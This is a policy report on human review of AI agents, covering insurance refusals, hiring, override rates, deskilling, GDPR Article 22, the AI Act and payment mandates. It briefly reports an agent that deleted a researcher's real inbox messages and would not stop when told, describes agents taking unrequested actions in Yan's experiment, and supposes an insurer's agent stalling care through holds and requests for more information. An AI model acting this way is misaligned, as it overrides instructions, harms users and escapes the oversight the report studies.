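The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran the experiment on hiring and lending that the European Data Protection Supervisor cites. Its participants followed the AI too little, the opposite of the radiologists' problem.

In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues first had 528 people in Italy and Germany do a timed addition task and decide how much of a loan to repay. They used the results to train models that predicted who would do well. A "fair" model ignored gender and nationality, while a "generic" model used both and favoured men strongly and Germans somewhat.

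Then 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. About a third had no AI, a third had the fair version and a third had the generic one. The researchers told them which version they had, and warned those with the generic version that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. The researchers also paid the professionals according to how well one of their chosen applicants had done, so the best strategy for most of them was to follow whichever version they had every time.

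When the AI's output clearly favoured one applicant, the professionals chose that person only about 55% of the time. The generic version still influenced their choices. Professionals without AI slightly favoured women, while those using the generic version favoured men.

The reviewers often used their own judgment, but not to remove the bias they had been warned about. The task was artificial, since employers don't hire accountants for adding up numbers in five minutes. Still, the result shows that reviewers can overrule a system often and leave its main fault in place.

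Medical Economics reports that about three-quarters of studies on the subject have found algorithm aversion, a tendency to reject an algorithm's advice even after hearing that it makes fewer mistakes. Physicians and other highly trained experts show it most strongly. The insurer's clinicians might therefore reject some of the agent's sound refusals and accept some unsound ones.

Recruiters did better in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026). When they reviewed an AI system's suggested candidates, a measure of gender fairness rose from at most 0.699 to 0.791. Recruiters who searched without the AI's suggestions scored 0.813, so review made up most, but not all, of the difference.

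### When people and AI do better together

Results vary widely between individual experiments. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled more than 100 of them, mostly involving older kinds of AI. On average, people and AI together performed 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. Combining them produced gains on tasks where people were better than the AI, and losses where the AI was better.

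The same researchers repeated the exercise for generative AI in October 2026. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to search the literature and extract 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. People with AI outperformed people without it by 0.53 standard deviations, which would put the typical person with AI ahead of about 70% of people working alone. But in the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI by itself, people with AI did worse than whichever of the two did better alone, by 0.35 standard deviations.

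Both results can hold at once. Suppose the insurer's clinicians decide 85% of cases correctly by themselves, the agent 95%, and the two together 90%. The agent has improved the clinicians' decisions, but their review has made the agent's decisions worse. The relevant comparison depends on what would happen without the review. If the law requires a clinician, the insurer should compare the pair with the clinician alone. Someone deciding whether to keep that law would also want to know how the agent performs alone.

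People and AI did better together when each handled different parts of a task. This suggests giving the insurer's clinician work that the agent can't do, such as phoning the patient, instead of asking her to repeat its search. Vaccaro and colleagues caution that they can't tell whether dividing the work caused the improvement. Their averages also combine accuracy with speed and creative quality, so they are only a rough guide to how well people catch errors.

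### Cigna's denials and Poland's job centres

Doctors using PxDx, the Cigna system behind the 2023 lawsuit, may not have looked at the cases they were reviewing, as reviewers in experiments do. Citing internal documents, ProPublica reported that Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims through the system in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That comes to about 100 hours of work, compared with 50,000 hours if each claim had taken ten minutes. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in those two months.

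Former employees told ProPublica that the doctors saw no patient records. Cigna denies that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. If the employees are right, the doctors had almost no chance of finding an error, and the figures can't show how well they would have done if they had read the records.

One patient's appeal shows how an error can survive further review. Nick van Terheyden, a physician, had a $350 blood test that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency, but Cigna refused to pay because it considered the test unnecessary. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because van Terheyden had no previously documented deficiency. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer found it justified, and Cigna paid. Cigna expected only about 5% of patients to appeal such denials, so successful appeals would reveal few of its mistakes.

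From 2014 to 2019, Poland's job centres used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three groups. Staff had the final say but changed the algorithm's choice in fewer than 4% of cases.

Some of this was probably rubber-stamping. According to GISWatch's *Algorithms deciding the future of social rights* (2019), many staff treated the computer as the final decision-maker, and 44% said it was no use in their daily work. HIIG, a Berlin institute that studies the internet and society, adds that the rules made it hard to change a person's category. Staff also had to explain in writing why they changed a category, but not why they kept it.

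But the override rate understates staff's influence. They interviewed each person and entered many of the answers that the software scored, and some staff chose answers that would put the person in the group they wanted. The software's recommendation then matched their view, so the system recorded no override.

It is also unclear how many overrides there should have been. The labour ministry had adjusted the formula so that about 60% of people would fall into the middle group, and it never tested whether the groups matched what people needed. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that nobody can judge whether a decision was biased without knowing the right answer, and in Poland there was no agreed right answer.

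### Hotline workers who made up for a wrong score

Staff at an American child welfare hotline did correct their system. They used a computer's risk score to help decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to send for investigation. For some families, the software had miscalculated the inputs about earlier contact with the welfare system, so the score was wrong. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) compared the scores that workers saw with the scores they should have seen.

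When the displayed score was too low, workers were more likely to send the case for investigation anyway. They seem to have had good reason to be concerned. In one group of these cases, where the displayed score was moderately high but the true score was higher, investigators accepted more than half for services.

The workers could catch the software's errors without knowing it was faulty. *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* explains in its summary of the study that they could see the correct history in their other data systems. They also had information from the call itself. The radiologists had only the image, and a clinician who sees only the agent's summary has even less.

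The study is old and involves a simple scoring tool, but it is more relevant to the insurer than some newer laboratory experiments because the errors were real and the workers were doing their ordinary jobs. It also suggests that people who miss planted errors in an experiment might catch some errors at work, where they have more information.

### Why a low override rate doesn't prove rubber-stamping

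Reviewers can have an override rate of 4%, or even 1%, and still catch every error, because the rate depends partly on how often the agent is wrong. If an agent makes 1,000 recommendations and 20 are wrong, a reviewer who changes exactly those 20 has an override rate of 2%. If only five are wrong, a perfect reviewer's rate falls to 0.5%.

| Reviewer | Errors corrected | Sound recommendations changed | Override rate | Wrong decisions at the end |
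|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 20 | 0 | 2% | 0 |
| Rubber-stamps everything | 0 | 0 | 0% | 20 |
| Careful, but misses half the errors | 10 | 0 | 1% | 10 |
| Overrides the wrong cases | 5 | 15 | 2% | 30 |

The perfect reviewer and the one who overrides sound decisions have the same override rate, but the second leaves the insurer with more wrong decisions than no review would. A regulator who required a minimum override rate would make this worse, because reviewers could meet it by changing sound decisions.

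An override rate is much more useful alongside an independent estimate of the agent's errors. If outside doctors found that 20 in every 1,000 recommendations were wrong, and the reviewers had changed only five, the reviewers must have missed at least 15. They might have missed all 20, so the insurer would have to check whether the five they changed were among the wrong ones.

A rate of exactly zero over a long period is harder to excuse. At 200 reviews a day and an error rate of 2%, the insurer's clinicians should see about four errors a day, or 80 in a month of 20 working days. If they changed nothing all month, either the agent is far more accurate than anyone thought or they are not reviewing its work.

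### Loss of skill

Reviewers who are good at finding errors now may lose that skill. The most discussed evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Medical Economics says the loss of skill among endoscopists exposed to AI is already documented.

The main study, which Budzyń and colleagues published in 2025, covered four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help spot polyps. The researchers looked only at colonoscopies that experienced doctors performed without the AI. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the AI arrived and in 22.4% in the three months after.

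The study was observational, so the two groups of patients may have differed in ways that explain part of the drop. Three months also seems a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill. They may instead have got used to relying on the AI and searched less carefully without it. That would be easier to reverse than a lost skill, but the effect on a patient examined without AI would be the same.

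These doctors were working alone, not reviewing a machine's output. But the insurer's clinician relies on a similar ability when she checks a draft, because she has to find something in the record that the agent didn't. Evidence on longer periods is limited. Vaccaro and colleagues say their averages do not establish how working with AI affects learning or skill retention.

The insurer could watch for a decline in clinicians' skill by having each of them decide a few cases a week from the record, without the agent's draft. If a clinician began to overlook documents that she would have found a year earlier, the insurer would know before many patients suffered. Deciding these cases might also slow the decline.

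### What helps reviewers find errors

Independent information has the best support, mainly because of the hotline workers. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer more to AI when its output is harder to check. The insurer should therefore make checking easy, for instance by opening the full record beside the draft. The clickable outputs that Passi and Singh propose would help the clinician verify the sessions the agent had counted, but not find the missing letter. A list of the pages the agent could not read would lead her to it.

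Explanations have a mixed record. In a study covered by AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, heatmaps cut the rate at which wrong AI output misled junior radiologists from 41.7% to 20.0%. But in *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, showing doctors a language model's reasoning did not reduce the effect of its biased answers. The difference may be because a heatmap shows radiologists which part of the image to check, while written reasoning can be convincing without giving doctors anything specific to check.

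Several radiologists advise forming a view before looking at the machine's answer. Pesapane, in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, calls this "the cheapest available protection" against anchoring on someone else's answer. It adds little work for a radiologist who would read the mammogram anyway. At the insurer, clinicians might have to work up all 200 cases from the record, which would remove much of the reason for having the agent draft them. To reduce that work, the clinician could record only the fact that decides the case. She would count the weeks of physiotherapy before the software showed her the agent's count, and the software would flag any difference.

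This won't protect the clinician completely. The doctors in the study of rare blood diseases gave their own answer first, and some still did worse after seeing a biased answer. But the software would at least record what she thought before she saw the draft, so the insurer could tell whether the agent had changed her mind.

Time also matters, though none of these experiments compared reviewers given one minute with those given ten. The main argument for ten minutes is that nobody can read a long medical record in one minute. The trial in Pakistan suggests that extra time is not enough if reviewers spend it reading persuasive advice.

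Participants in Gaudeul and colleagues' study complained that they weren't told whether their decisions or the AI's had turned out well, and asked for better guidance on when to override it. Pesapane suggests that doctors write one line each time they and the AI disagree, so that after a year they know where it tends to fail. The insurer could also tell a clinician whenever a patient wins an appeal against a refusal she approved. But if as few patients appeal as Cigna expected, she would hear about only a small share of her mistakes and might conclude that she makes very few.

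### A study that would settle the question for agents

The people in these studies reviewed a score, a mark on an image or a written recommendation, not the work of an agent that gathered its own evidence over 20 steps. A radiologist sees the same mammogram as the AI, but the insurer's clinician may see only what the agent selected. This could make agents' errors harder to catch than those in the experiments.

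The errors would also be rarer than in the experiments on mammograms and diagnosis, where 23% to 50% of cases contained a planted or selected error of the kind that misled people. Diagnostic Imaging (2025) quotes Jeremy Wolfe, a Harvard researcher who studies visual search, as saying that readers miss a larger share of cancers as cancer becomes rarer. If the same is true of an agent's mistakes, reviewers who face a 2% error rate will miss a larger share of them than the experiments suggest. But no patient was harmed when a participant got a test case wrong, and people may take more care when a patient could be.

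A convincing study would use clinicians who review coverage decisions for a living, at their normal pace, with real records and an agent in current use. It would randomly assign cases to different kinds of review:

- one minute with the agent's summary
- ten minutes with the summary and the full record
- ten minutes in which the clinician records the deciding fact before seeing the draft.

A fourth group of cases would go to clinicians working without the agent, so the study could compare review with how insurers decided before. Scoring the agent's drafts before review would show how well it does alone. Independent doctors would establish the right answer in each case and count both the errors that reviewers caught and the sound decisions that reviewers changed to wrong ones. The study should last at least a year, because a short one would miss any loss of skill.

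Such a study would have to test each method on about 93 errors to have the usual 80% chance of detecting the difference between a method that catches 50% of errors and one that catches 70%. If 2% of cases contain errors, the two methods together would need 9,300 cases. The insurer produces that many refusals and partial approvals in about nine weeks, but finding the errors would take two independent doctors a total of 3,100 hours if each spent ten minutes on every case.

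Planting errors takes much less work, because the researchers already know where they are. But the insurer's 200 real cases a day might contain four genuine errors, so adding ten more would more than triple the error rate and could make the clinicians unusually alert. Adding two a day would raise the rate only from 2% to about 3%, but collecting the 186 errors would then take about 19 weeks. The researchers would also have to hold back every planted refusal so that no patient received a refusal letter.

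## Which step of an agent's work is the decision that needs review

The radiologists and recruiters in those experiments knew what they were reviewing, because the researchers gave them a particular image, score or recommendation. The insurer's agent makes about 20 tool calls before there is a letter to review, and an early call can determine the letter's content. A rule that a person must review "the decision" has to apply to some part of that sequence, but few of the rules make clear which part.

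### How an early step settles the outcome

The agent gathers records, chooses which to read, summarises them, applies the coverage criteria, drafts a letter and sends it. In the knee case, it in effect refused the scan at the second step, when it skipped the scanned letter from the other clinic. Its later steps were correct given the four weeks of physiotherapy shown in the records it did read.

| Step | How it can settle the outcome | What someone reading only the draft sees |
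|---|---|---|
| Gathering records | The agent searches one clinic's system and not another's | No sign that anything is missing |
| Choosing which to read | It skips a scanned letter | At best, a list of the documents it read |
| Summarising | "Stopped because the knee locked" becomes "stopped after four weeks" | A shorter, tidier history |
| Applying the criteria | It counts sessions when the rule counts weeks | Reasoning that she can check against the rule |
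| Drafting | It offers six sessions when the doctor asked for twelve | The proposed outcome |
| Sending | The letter goes out before anyone has looked | Nothing until afterwards |

Suppose each step has a 1% chance of introducing a mistake that changes the outcome. About 59 of the day's 1,000 requests would go wrong, and in about 30 of them the mistake would come from the first three steps. A clinician who checks only whether the draft follows from the summary could do that perfectly and still miss those 30. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) describes the more general problem that a supervisor may see only the final output when the event that mattered happened in a retrieval step, a delegated subtask or another company's service.

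European lawyers were arguing about which step counts as the decision well before AI agents were in use. The legal scholar Lee Bygrave took a decision to mean adopting a stance towards a person, as distinct from the stages that prepare or support it. On that view, only the insurer's refusal is a decision. Davis and Schwemer (2023), in *Rethinking Decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR*, prefer a wider reading, under which a recommendation can itself be a decision if it leads to a particular result for someone. Their example is a search tool that finds similar past cases for an official ruling on a welfare benefit. They acknowledge the obvious objection that this reading would leave the word "solely" in Article 22 with little effect.

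The Court of Justice moved some way towards them in SCHUFA, although a credit score is much closer to an answer than a list of documents. In *Is That Your Final Decision?* (2021), Binns and Veale doubted that courts or regulators could find a clear and consistent interpretation for processes with several stages.

If every step that influenced the outcome counted as a decision that needs review, the insurer would again have to approve 20,000 tool calls a day. It seems better to treat the refusal as the decision and require the reviewer to check the record the agent searched as well as its draft. The Medicare and California insurance rules already work roughly this way. But such a rule applies only when there is a refusal for somebody to review, and an agent can leave a person worse off in several ways without producing one.

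### Ranking and filtering

Suppose an employer asks an agent to pick 20 of 500 applications for a recruiter to consider. The recruiter may read all 20 carefully, but no person has read the 480 that the agent rejected. Reading those would take 80 hours at ten minutes each, which is the work the employer wanted to avoid.

Anthropic's policy covers this case because it applies to ranking or screening for jobs, homes and university places, as well as setting priority on healthcare waiting lists. A qualified person must therefore review the result before the employer acts on it. Anthropic does not explain what reviewing a ranking involves. The recruiter might have to read all 500 applications, or it might be enough to check the agent's method and the applicants just below the cut-off. OpenAI's wording about "other steps" that materially affect a person is broad enough to include a shortlist, but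 OpenAI doesn't define review, so it is also unclear how much the recruiter would have to check.

The 480 applicants have a good argument under Article 22 of the GDPR that a machine alone rejected them. Binns and Veale warn that an automated early stage can rule out some outcomes no matter how much human input follows. They also raise the harder question of whether an effect has to be real or only possible to count as significant. An applicant whom the agent ranked 300th might not have got the job anyway, so it is unclear whether she could complain about how she was rejected.

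The EU AI Act may deal with filtering more firmly. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would treat linked components as one system if their joint output materially influences a decision about an individual, and would apply this rule to agents. A provider could therefore not escape the high-risk rules by splitting an agent into harmless-looking parts. It also could not escape them just by adding a human reviewer, because the Commission regards human oversight as a requirement for high-risk systems.

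Purely preparatory functions could still be exempt, but only if they are separable and don't feed outputs that materially influence the case. Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #32* (2026), a law firm's guide to the draft guidelines, notes that a system goes beyond a procedural task if it labels material "useful" or "less useful" for a human assessment. An agent that indexed every page of a patient's record for a public health scheme might then be exempt, while one that picked the pages a clinician would see probably would not. The knee case requires this distinction. However, the guidelines won't bind the courts even when final, and a private insurer's coverage decisions seem to fall outside the Act's high-risk list.

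### Rules that a person set earlier

The insurer's medical director could approve a rule in January that patients must complete six weeks of physiotherapy before a knee scan. When the agent applies the rule to refuse a scan in June, the insurer might argue that a human made the decision in January.

Anthropic exempts an agent that carries out a decision a person has already made, but the text weighs against the insurer using that exemption for its January rule. Anthropic exempts fixed rules separately, and only if the model exercises no judgment about the individual. That condition would be pointless if approving any rule counted as deciding every later case. OpenAI's policy has no exemption for fixed rules.

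A more careful insurer could divide the work. Claude reads the record and reports a number of weeks, a conventional program compares that number with six, and a mailing system sends the refusal. Anthropic's policy exempts internal summaries and analysis that are not the "ultimate" recommendation, and the conventional program isn't an Anthropic product. Each part looks exempt, but together they can refuse a patient because Claude missed a page. Anthropic would presumably reply that the count of weeks was in effect the recommendation, because no later step involved judgment. That seems right, but the policy doesn't say so explicitly.

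The AI Act could have a similar gap, because it doesn't cover software that only executes rules written by people. The European Commission confirms in its draft that some automated decision-making systems fall outside the Act because they don't meet its definition of AI. The Act would probably apply to the divided version, since the result depends on Claude's count. If a clerk typed in the number of weeks instead, no AI system would be involved and the Act would not apply.

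Article 22, by contrast, covers automated processing of any kind, so it applies to a refusal by a simple formula as well as one by a language model. The director's approval of the rule would not count as human review, because the EU regulators' guidelines require a reviewer to consider the relevant data about the person, and the director knew nothing about this patient. A Medicare Advantage plan could not rely on the January approval either, because a health professional must review each refusal based on medical necessity.

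### Delay and silence

If the agent asks the doctor for more records and nobody replies, the patient goes without the scan, as she would after a refusal, but has no letter to contest. Delay also saves the insurer money. If the agent puts 50 of the day's 150 intended refusals on hold, the clinicians have 150 cases to review instead of 200. That takes 25 hours instead of 33, and nobody has broken a rule about reviewing refusals.

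Neither vendor's policy mentions delay. OpenAI's "other steps" could include putting a request on hold, but an agent's never returning to a file hardly counts as a step. Anthropic's entry on waiting lists covers a choice about who waits longest, but doesn't obviously cover a request that has stalled. Article 22 is no clearer. The GDPR's preamble says a decision may include a "measure", and a hold that leaves someone without treatment for two months might qualify, but there appears to be no ruling on this.

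American insurance law is ahead in dealing with delay because insurers were slow to decide requests long before they used AI agents. California bans AI systems that delay care on grounds of medical necessity. Under the Medicare Advantage rules, a plan that misses its deadline is legally treated as having refused the request, so the patient can appeal. Michigan treats a non-urgent request as granted if the insurer does not approve it, refuse it or ask for more information within seven days.

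Michigan's rule gives the insurer a strong reason to answer, but an agent can easily use the rule's third option, asking for more information. These requests used to take an employee some effort, which limited how often insurers made them. An agent can write a plausible question about every file in seconds, and each question gives the insurer more time. A clinician should therefore probably approve requests for information that put care on hold, or at least see how many the agent sends and how many go unanswered.

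### A second AI system as the reviewer

An insurer could also have a second model review the agent's drafts and pass only the doubtful ones to a clinician. If the second model flagged 20 of the 200 refusals and partial approvals, human review would take about three hours and twenty minutes a day. The other 180 letters would go out with no person involved.

The rules are clearer on this than on delay. Like an action classifier, the second model can't supply the human review that both vendors require. OpenAI doesn't specify whether review must reach every case, so an insurer might argue that a human reviews the process as a whole. The Medicare rule doesn't allow that argument. Under Article 22, the 180 would be solely automated decisions even though the insurer's clinicians reviewed the other 20 properly. Binns and Veale describe this as a distinct problem, where an organisation has adequate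 human input in general but automates the decision for some people.

Agreement between two models is also weaker evidence than it looks, because both may fail to read the same scanned letter. A second model is more useful as an aid to a person who still sees each case. *LLM-based Agentic Reasoning Frameworks* (2025) suggests that a reviewer who receives work from software needs the evidence, the proposed action, any remaining uncertainties, and the authority to pause or reject the action. A model could prepare this information without breaking any of these rules.

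### When the agent acts for the person affected

In the examples so far, the agent has worked for an institution that decides about someone else, whereas a personal agent works for the person its decisions affect. A subscriber tells her agent to buy a television if the price drops below $700, and it does so while she is asleep. She set the goal and will pay, but she reviewed nothing between the instruction and the purchase.

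US contract law has accepted such purchases for a quarter of a century. Every state except New York has adopted the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws' *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a model statute, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. The Act defines an electronic agent as a program or other automated means that acts "without review or action by an individual". Under Massachusetts's version, in the Massachusetts General Court's *Automated transactions; contracts*, two such agents can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did. The drafters had simple ordering programs in mind, but their commentary anticipated that programs might one day act autonomously and left courts to interpret the definition accordingly. Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* concludes that the Act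 supports treating purchases by today's shopping agents as valid.

The Act also gives some relief for mistakes. If someone ordering from a shop's automated system types 11 instead of 1, and the system gives her no chance to prevent or correct the error, she can cancel. She must tell the seller promptly, follow reasonable instructions for returning the goods, and not have benefited from them. The seller's terms can't remove this right.

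But the right covers only errors that an individual makes in dealing with another party's electronic agent. It doesn't cover errors by her own agent, which are the kind a subscriber with a personal agent is most likely to suffer. If her agent orders 11 televisions, she made no error herself, and the shop's system may well have shown a confirmation page that the agent clicked through. She would have to rely on the ordinary law of mistake, which is less generous when the seller had no reason to suspect a mistake.

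An advance instruction is still not a form of review, and the Act enforces the contract even though nobody reviewed it. It can do so because the buyer chose the agent, bears most of the loss, and can often return the television. The patient with the knee injury did not choose the insurer's agent and can't reverse a refusal the way a buyer can return a purchase.

### Payment mandates

Payment companies have been building records of what a user told an agent to do. Under Google's Agent Payments Protocol, as announced in September 2025, a user who is present approves a specific basket of goods and its price, and her device signs that approval cryptographically. If she expects to be absent, she signs an "intent mandate" beforehand with conditions such as a price limit and an expiry date, and the agent can complete a purchase that meets them. The same month, OpenAI and the payments company Stripe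 announced a scheme that gives the seller a payment token limited to one merchant and a maximum amount.

When a shopper signs for a particular basket, she gives approval in the human-in-the-loop sense, because nothing is bought until she has seen what is in it. If she instead signs an intent mandate and the agent buys a refurbished television for $690, the record shows that she allowed a television under $700, but not whether she would have wanted this one.

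The mandate could still help the cardholder when the agent spends more than it allows. US federal law caps a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use of a credit card at $50, but the cap doesn't apply if whoever used the card had actual or apparent authority. How that test applies to software is unsettled. If the mandate's limit is $700 and the agent spends $1,100, a seller that received the mandate can hardly claim it believed the agent had permission to spend that much.

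The UN's trade law commission, UNCITRAL, adopted a comparable rule in a 2024 model law on automated contracting. A party can't rely on an action by the other side's automated system if the other side could not reasonably have expected that action and the first party knew or should have known this. The rule applies only in countries that enact it. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026), in *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions*, are drafting terms that companies could adopt by agreement, but these are for contracts between businesses, and a consumer buying a television has little chance to negotiate any terms.

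### Whether advance instructions count as review

Baum and colleagues make the best argument that instructions can be a real form of oversight. In their account, a person sets rules, values and conditions for handing a case back, lets the agent act within them, then inspects what it did and revises the instructions. They think this can satisfy Article 14 of the AI Act.

They also make clear how much the person has to write down. A manager can ask an employee whether he sees why something matters, and correct him if he doesn't. An agent may follow each instruction but miss its purpose, much as a self-driving car can brake and merge correctly without accounting for its passenger's preference for safety over speed. The instructions may be incomplete, the software may fail to carry them out, or nobody may read the logs afterwards.

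Their account fits the television buyer better than the insurer because they limit it to one person supervising agents and exclude cases where an institution gives the instructions. Inspecting the log afterwards also protects the buyer more than the patient. A buyer who finds a bad purchase can return it and tighten her instructions, whereas the insurer's improved instructions would help only later patients.

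Under the vendors' rules, whether an instruction counts as review probably depends on how much it leaves open. Ordinary purchases are unlikely to count as high-stakes actions under OpenAI's policy, but insurance claims and visa applications are more likely to. Someone who reads the finished form and tells her agent to file it on Friday has reviewed it, even though she will be absent when the agent files it. If she instead tells the agent to fill in whatever the form requires and submit it, she hasn't reviewed the submission, because it didn't exist when she gave the instruction. OpenAI's policy doesn't make this distinction, though its wording would allow it.

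Sometimes a signature determines which step needs review. A US taxpayer who signs a federal income tax return declares under penalty of perjury that she has examined it. She can't truthfully declare this if an agent completes and signs the return overnight. Anthropic treats preparing a tax return for someone to sign as high-risk and requires a qualified reviewer. It is unclear how this requirement applies to someone who uses Claude for her own return. On a literal reading, she would need enough training or experience to evaluate the output, and many people use such tools because they lack that background.

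An insurer might borrow the idea of advance permission by having customers agree to automated decisions when they join. European law allows this but doesn't treat it as review. A customer who gives explicit consent under Article 22 agrees to do without a reviewer at first but keeps the right to ask for one.

### What regulators and courts could clarify

The EU has given agents little specific attention. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) found that the European AI Office had published no guidance on them by early 2026, and that the AI Act's official help desk called its own views preliminary. The paper advises providers to start by listing all of an agent's external actions, the data it moves and the people it affects. The Commission's May draft has since partly addressed the lack of guidance by treating an agent's linked actions as one system. If the final text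 keeps that principle and includes an example of an agent that selects evidence, it would answer much of the question about early steps for systems on the high-risk list.

The most useful case for clarifying Article 22 would involve an organisation that runs its own agent and a claimant whom the agent filtered out before any employee saw her file. SCHUFA doesn't settle whether choosing the documents or the shortlist can count as the decision. The court might also rule on whether a reviewer who never saw the excluded material took part in the decision at all. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) argues that Article 22 puts too much weight on whether a person was present in the process, because someone who must click "approve" on every case may exercise no judgment. If the court considered what the reviewer could have found out, its ruling would partly answer that criticism.

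OpenAI could state now whether review must follow the final draft of a submission, and Anthropic could state whether approving a rule ever counts as deciding the cases under it. Insurance regulators could treat a hold longer than a fixed number of days as a refusal that a clinician must review, whatever reason the agent gave for it. In the United States, a court or legislature needs to settle whether the relief for electronic errors covers mistakes by the buyer's own agent. Until then, a subscriber whose agent buys 11 televisions by mistake depends mostly on the shop's returns policy.

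## What oversight is realistic for agents

With about five clinicians, the insurer can review every decision that gives a patient less than her doctor asked for. Each reviewer has roughly seven hours for reviewing in an eight-hour shift, after breaks and other work. At ten minutes each, the day's 150 refusals and 50 partial approvals take about 33 hours. Reviewing all 1,000 requests would take about 167 hours and require 24 reviewers.

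The number of reviewers in the table is the number of cases multiplied by the minutes per case, divided by the 420 minutes in a reviewer's day, and rounded up to a whole person.

| Cases reviewed per day | 1 minute each | 5 minutes each | 10 minutes each | 20 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 200 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
| 400 | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 1,000 | 3 | 12 | 24 | 48 |

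Halving the number of cases reviewed saves as much reviewer time as halving the time spent on each, but it leaves the remaining reviews as careful as before. Five reviewers can handle 210 cases a day, which leaves little slack when 200 come in. If one reviewer is ill, either 32 cases wait until the next day or the other four hurry.

If a clinician costs the insurer $90 an hour, a ten-minute review costs $15. Reviewing the 200 cases adds $3 to the average cost of a request, and reviewing every request adds $15. The insurer could afford either, since a knee scan costs far more, but most of the money for full review would be spent on cases where patients are getting what their doctor ordered. Having people approve the agent's 20,000 daily tool calls would be much harder, because it would take 48 people even at a minute per call.

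### Sorting actions by stakes and reversibility

Official guidance on agents mostly starts with how much harm an action could do and whether anyone could undo it. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's technology and media regulator, IMDA, recommends human approval for high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions such as making payments and sending messages, and unusual behaviour such as opening a database outside the agent's job. In *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), cybersecurity agencies from five countries recommend classifying actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. They also say that designers or operators, never the agent, should decide when an action needs approval.

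Alexander's *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (2026) reported in May that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, a global standard setter, thought overall accountability mattered more than having a human in the loop. The Board's final guidance in October still called for closer human oversight of riskier uses. The Board wants firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for human approval, according to The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026). The two positions are compatible if an accountable executive chooses the triggers.

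IMDA's framework includes a working example, CodeBuddy, a coding agent from the Chinese technology company Tencent. CodeBuddy reads files without asking. A user's permission to edit files lasts for one session, while permission to run a command can last for a whole project, though the software asks again if a later command looks suspicious. If the insurer sorted its agent's actions in a similar way, the agent could read records and update its own notes freely, but would need a clinician's approval for a refusal letter. That would replace 20 permission prompts per request with at most one.

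Payments are easier to oversee than medical decisions because software can enforce a cap. IMDA describes a payroll agent at Terminal 3, a data privacy company. Before each monthly run, the human resources director sets which employees' records the agent can use and the most it can pay out, and the hardware blocks anything beyond that. A payment within the cap can still be wrong, but the cap limits the loss.

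Sorting actions by type takes little further work once someone has classified them. But an action's type is a poor predictor of harm that depends on content. Reading files is the safest category in Tencent's scheme, yet the knee patient lost her scan because of what the insurer's agent failed to read.

The software also has to enforce the limits. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. It began deleting messages from her real inbox and didn't stop when she told it to. The insurer should therefore deny its own agent access to the system that mails refusals, instead of instructing it to wait.

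### When users do the sorting themselves

Yan's own experiment is one of the few direct comparisons of these arrangements. In it, 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what they had asked for. One group decided whether to approve each action. A second relied on a model that reviewed each action and referred some to the user. The third set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data.

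The standing rules protected people least, blocking about 20 percentage points less of the unrequested activity than approving every action did and about 14 points less than the reviewing model did. They cut prompts from 18 to about 11, but the total time was not reliably lower once Yan counted the time people spent setting the rules.

The participants mostly put off the decision, choosing "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went through under standing rules, users had approved 133 when the agent asked. The approvals weren't all mistakes, since some of the actions may have looked helpful and nobody was risking their own money or email. But the result is evidence against the hope that people will use rules to make these decisions in advance.

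An institution may find it easier than a shopper to commit to never allowing an action, because it can build the ban into its software and keep individual employees from changing it. Better approval prompts might help individuals. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, recommends that tools show more clearly what an action would do and whether it is reversible. It also recommends separate options for refusing one action and for ruling out a whole approach.

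### Approving plans and checking partway

A user who approves an agent's plan makes one decision instead of 20, and Claude Code's users do reject many plans. IMDA suggests letting people edit a plan before the agent starts, which is often more useful than a yes or no. However, *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* points out that someone who approves a high-level plan can't catch a wrong detail in a later step. For example, "Search the record, count the weeks of physiotherapy, apply the six-week rule" is a sound plan for every knee patient, so a reviewer can't tell from it that the agent will miss a letter in one patient's record.

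Some evidence supports having people check an agent's work partway through a task. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) reports an experiment with 48 people in which confirming the work at intermediate points cut completion time by about 14% compared with checking only at the end, and 81% of participants preferred it. An early check can stop later steps from building on a mistake. These results concern speed and preference, so they don't show that people found more errors.

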